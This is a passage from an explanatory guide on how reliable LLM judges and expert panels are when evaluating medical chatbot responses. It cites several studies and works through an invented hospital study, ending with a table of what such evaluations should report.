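An LLM judge can reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could identify medical answers that left out something important. In one case, a clinician and a judge both marked an answer about exercise in pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. When a judge and a clinician both marked an answer as incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

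The judges also did poorly at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues found that the chance of a judge scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The best of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, so stronger current models may do better.

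Judges and experts may also agree only because they share similar biases, as Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, which compared 11 models with human raters on 20 collections of judgements. If the pharmacists and the judge all favour long responses, the judge will pass the hospital's test and then reward length in thousands of conversations. The models in that study also matched non-experts better than experts on graded scores, so a test against crowd workers would have overstated their agreement with experts.

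A judge may be good enough to rank chatbots and still miss dangerous responses. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three physicians score the accuracy of answers about a group of rare diseases. GPT-4 scored 150 of the same answers, with a highly rated answer to each question for comparison. Its scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.758, but the correlation fell to 0.508 when the researchers split the answers into accurate and inaccurate.

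GPT-4 nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the physicians did, except for one neighbouring pair that it reversed. But it gave high scores to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease is inherited. A hospital could use such a judge to choose which chatbots the pharmacists should evaluate, but should not rely on it to clear individual responses as safe.

### Checking the experts themselves

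Experts can also agree on a persuasive wrong answer. In the 2023 study, every professional who compared the two replies about the swallowed toothpick preferred ChatGPT's, though a critic thought it was less accurate. Measuring agreement can't reveal such a mistake, so the hospital needs evidence from outside the panel.

For facts, a third pharmacist can check responses against the official product information. She should check all 16 responses that either pharmacist flagged as dangerous and a random 40 of the 184 that both passed. Suppose she confirms seven of the 16, three from A and four from B, and finds one dangerous response among the 40. At that rate, the first two pharmacists both missed about five dangerous responses in all, but with only 40 checked, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 24.

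If the hospital had checked only the flagged responses, it would have found the pharmacists' false alarms and none of their shared oversights.

Facts don't show whether a patient will understand the advice. To test this, the hospital can ask 200 volunteers to read one response each, half from A and half from B, and say what the patient should do tonight. Suppose 90 of A's 100 readers and 80 of B's give a safe answer. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20. That would weakly support Pharmacist 1's view that patients follow short answers better.

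Users' ratings are a weaker check. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six qualities, experts' ratings hardly matched theirs (median kappa 0.11), and crowd workers' matched somewhat better (0.33). The experts may have misjudged what comforts people, or, as the researchers suggest, users and crowd workers may both have given generous scores out of politeness. Asking what a patient would do next is less open to this politeness bias than asking how helpful the response felt.

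### What to report

Dinkar and colleagues could not tell how many people had taken part in the study they repeated, and the original paper reported no figure for agreement. They described their own study using the Human Evaluation Data Sheet, a standard form for human evaluations. A list shorter than this form covers what readers most need to know about expert judgements of chatbots.

| Topic | What to report |
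|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the judgements will inform, and the result that would change it |
| Material | How the researchers chose the conversations, which versions of the chatbots responded, and how many responses they left out |
| Experts | Number, qualifications, relevant experience, training, pay, and any ties to the developer |
| Task | The exact question, the rubric, the answer options, and what the screen showed and hid |
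| Assignment | Who judged what, in which order, and how many items had more than one judge |
| Agreement | The full table of verdicts, raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure with its interval, and separate figures for each criterion |
| Self-consistency | The number of repeats, the delay, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same |
| Disagreements | Their likely causes, and whether anyone changed a verdict after discussion |
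| Result | The score with its interval, how the researchers combined verdicts and counted ties, and whether the interval covers other experts |
| Outside checks | Verified errors, including errors that all the experts missed, and any evidence from users |
| LLM judge, if used | The model and its instructions, and its agreement with each expert beside the experts' agreement on the same items |
| Data | Every verdict with an anonymous code for the expert |

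The hospital's report on the invented study could then read as follows.

> A hospital wanted to choose between chatbots A and B for patients' questions about medicines. Two licensed pharmacists, one with several years in a warfarin clinic, separately compared the chatbots' responses in 100 conversations without knowing which chatbot wrote which. They could prefer either response, call a tie, mark both as bad, or decline to judge, and they also flagged responses that could harm the patient. Each pharmacist preferred A in 52 conversations and B in 32, and called 16 ties. They gave the same verdict in 68 conversations (kappa 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.62). When they judged some conversations again three weeks later, 75 of 80 verdicts were unchanged. They preferred different chatbots in 12 conversations, four times because of an oversight, twice because facts were missing, and six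 times because one valued brevity and the other completeness. With ties counted as half, A's preference score was 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68), an interval that includes uncertainty from the choice of conversations but not from the choice of pharmacists. One or both pharmacists flagged 16 of the 200 responses as dangerous, and both flagged four of these. A third pharmacist confirmed seven of the 16, three from A and four from B, and found one dangerous response among 40 that both had passed. Separately, 90 of 100 volunteers who read A's responses gave a safe answer about what to do next, compared with 80 of 100 who read B's. These two pharmacists moderately preferred A, and volunteers may find its advice easier to follow, but the results do not show that A is safer than B. The hospital will not offer either chatbot to patients until the developers have corrected the dangerous responses and a panel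 of eight pharmacists has judged new conversations.
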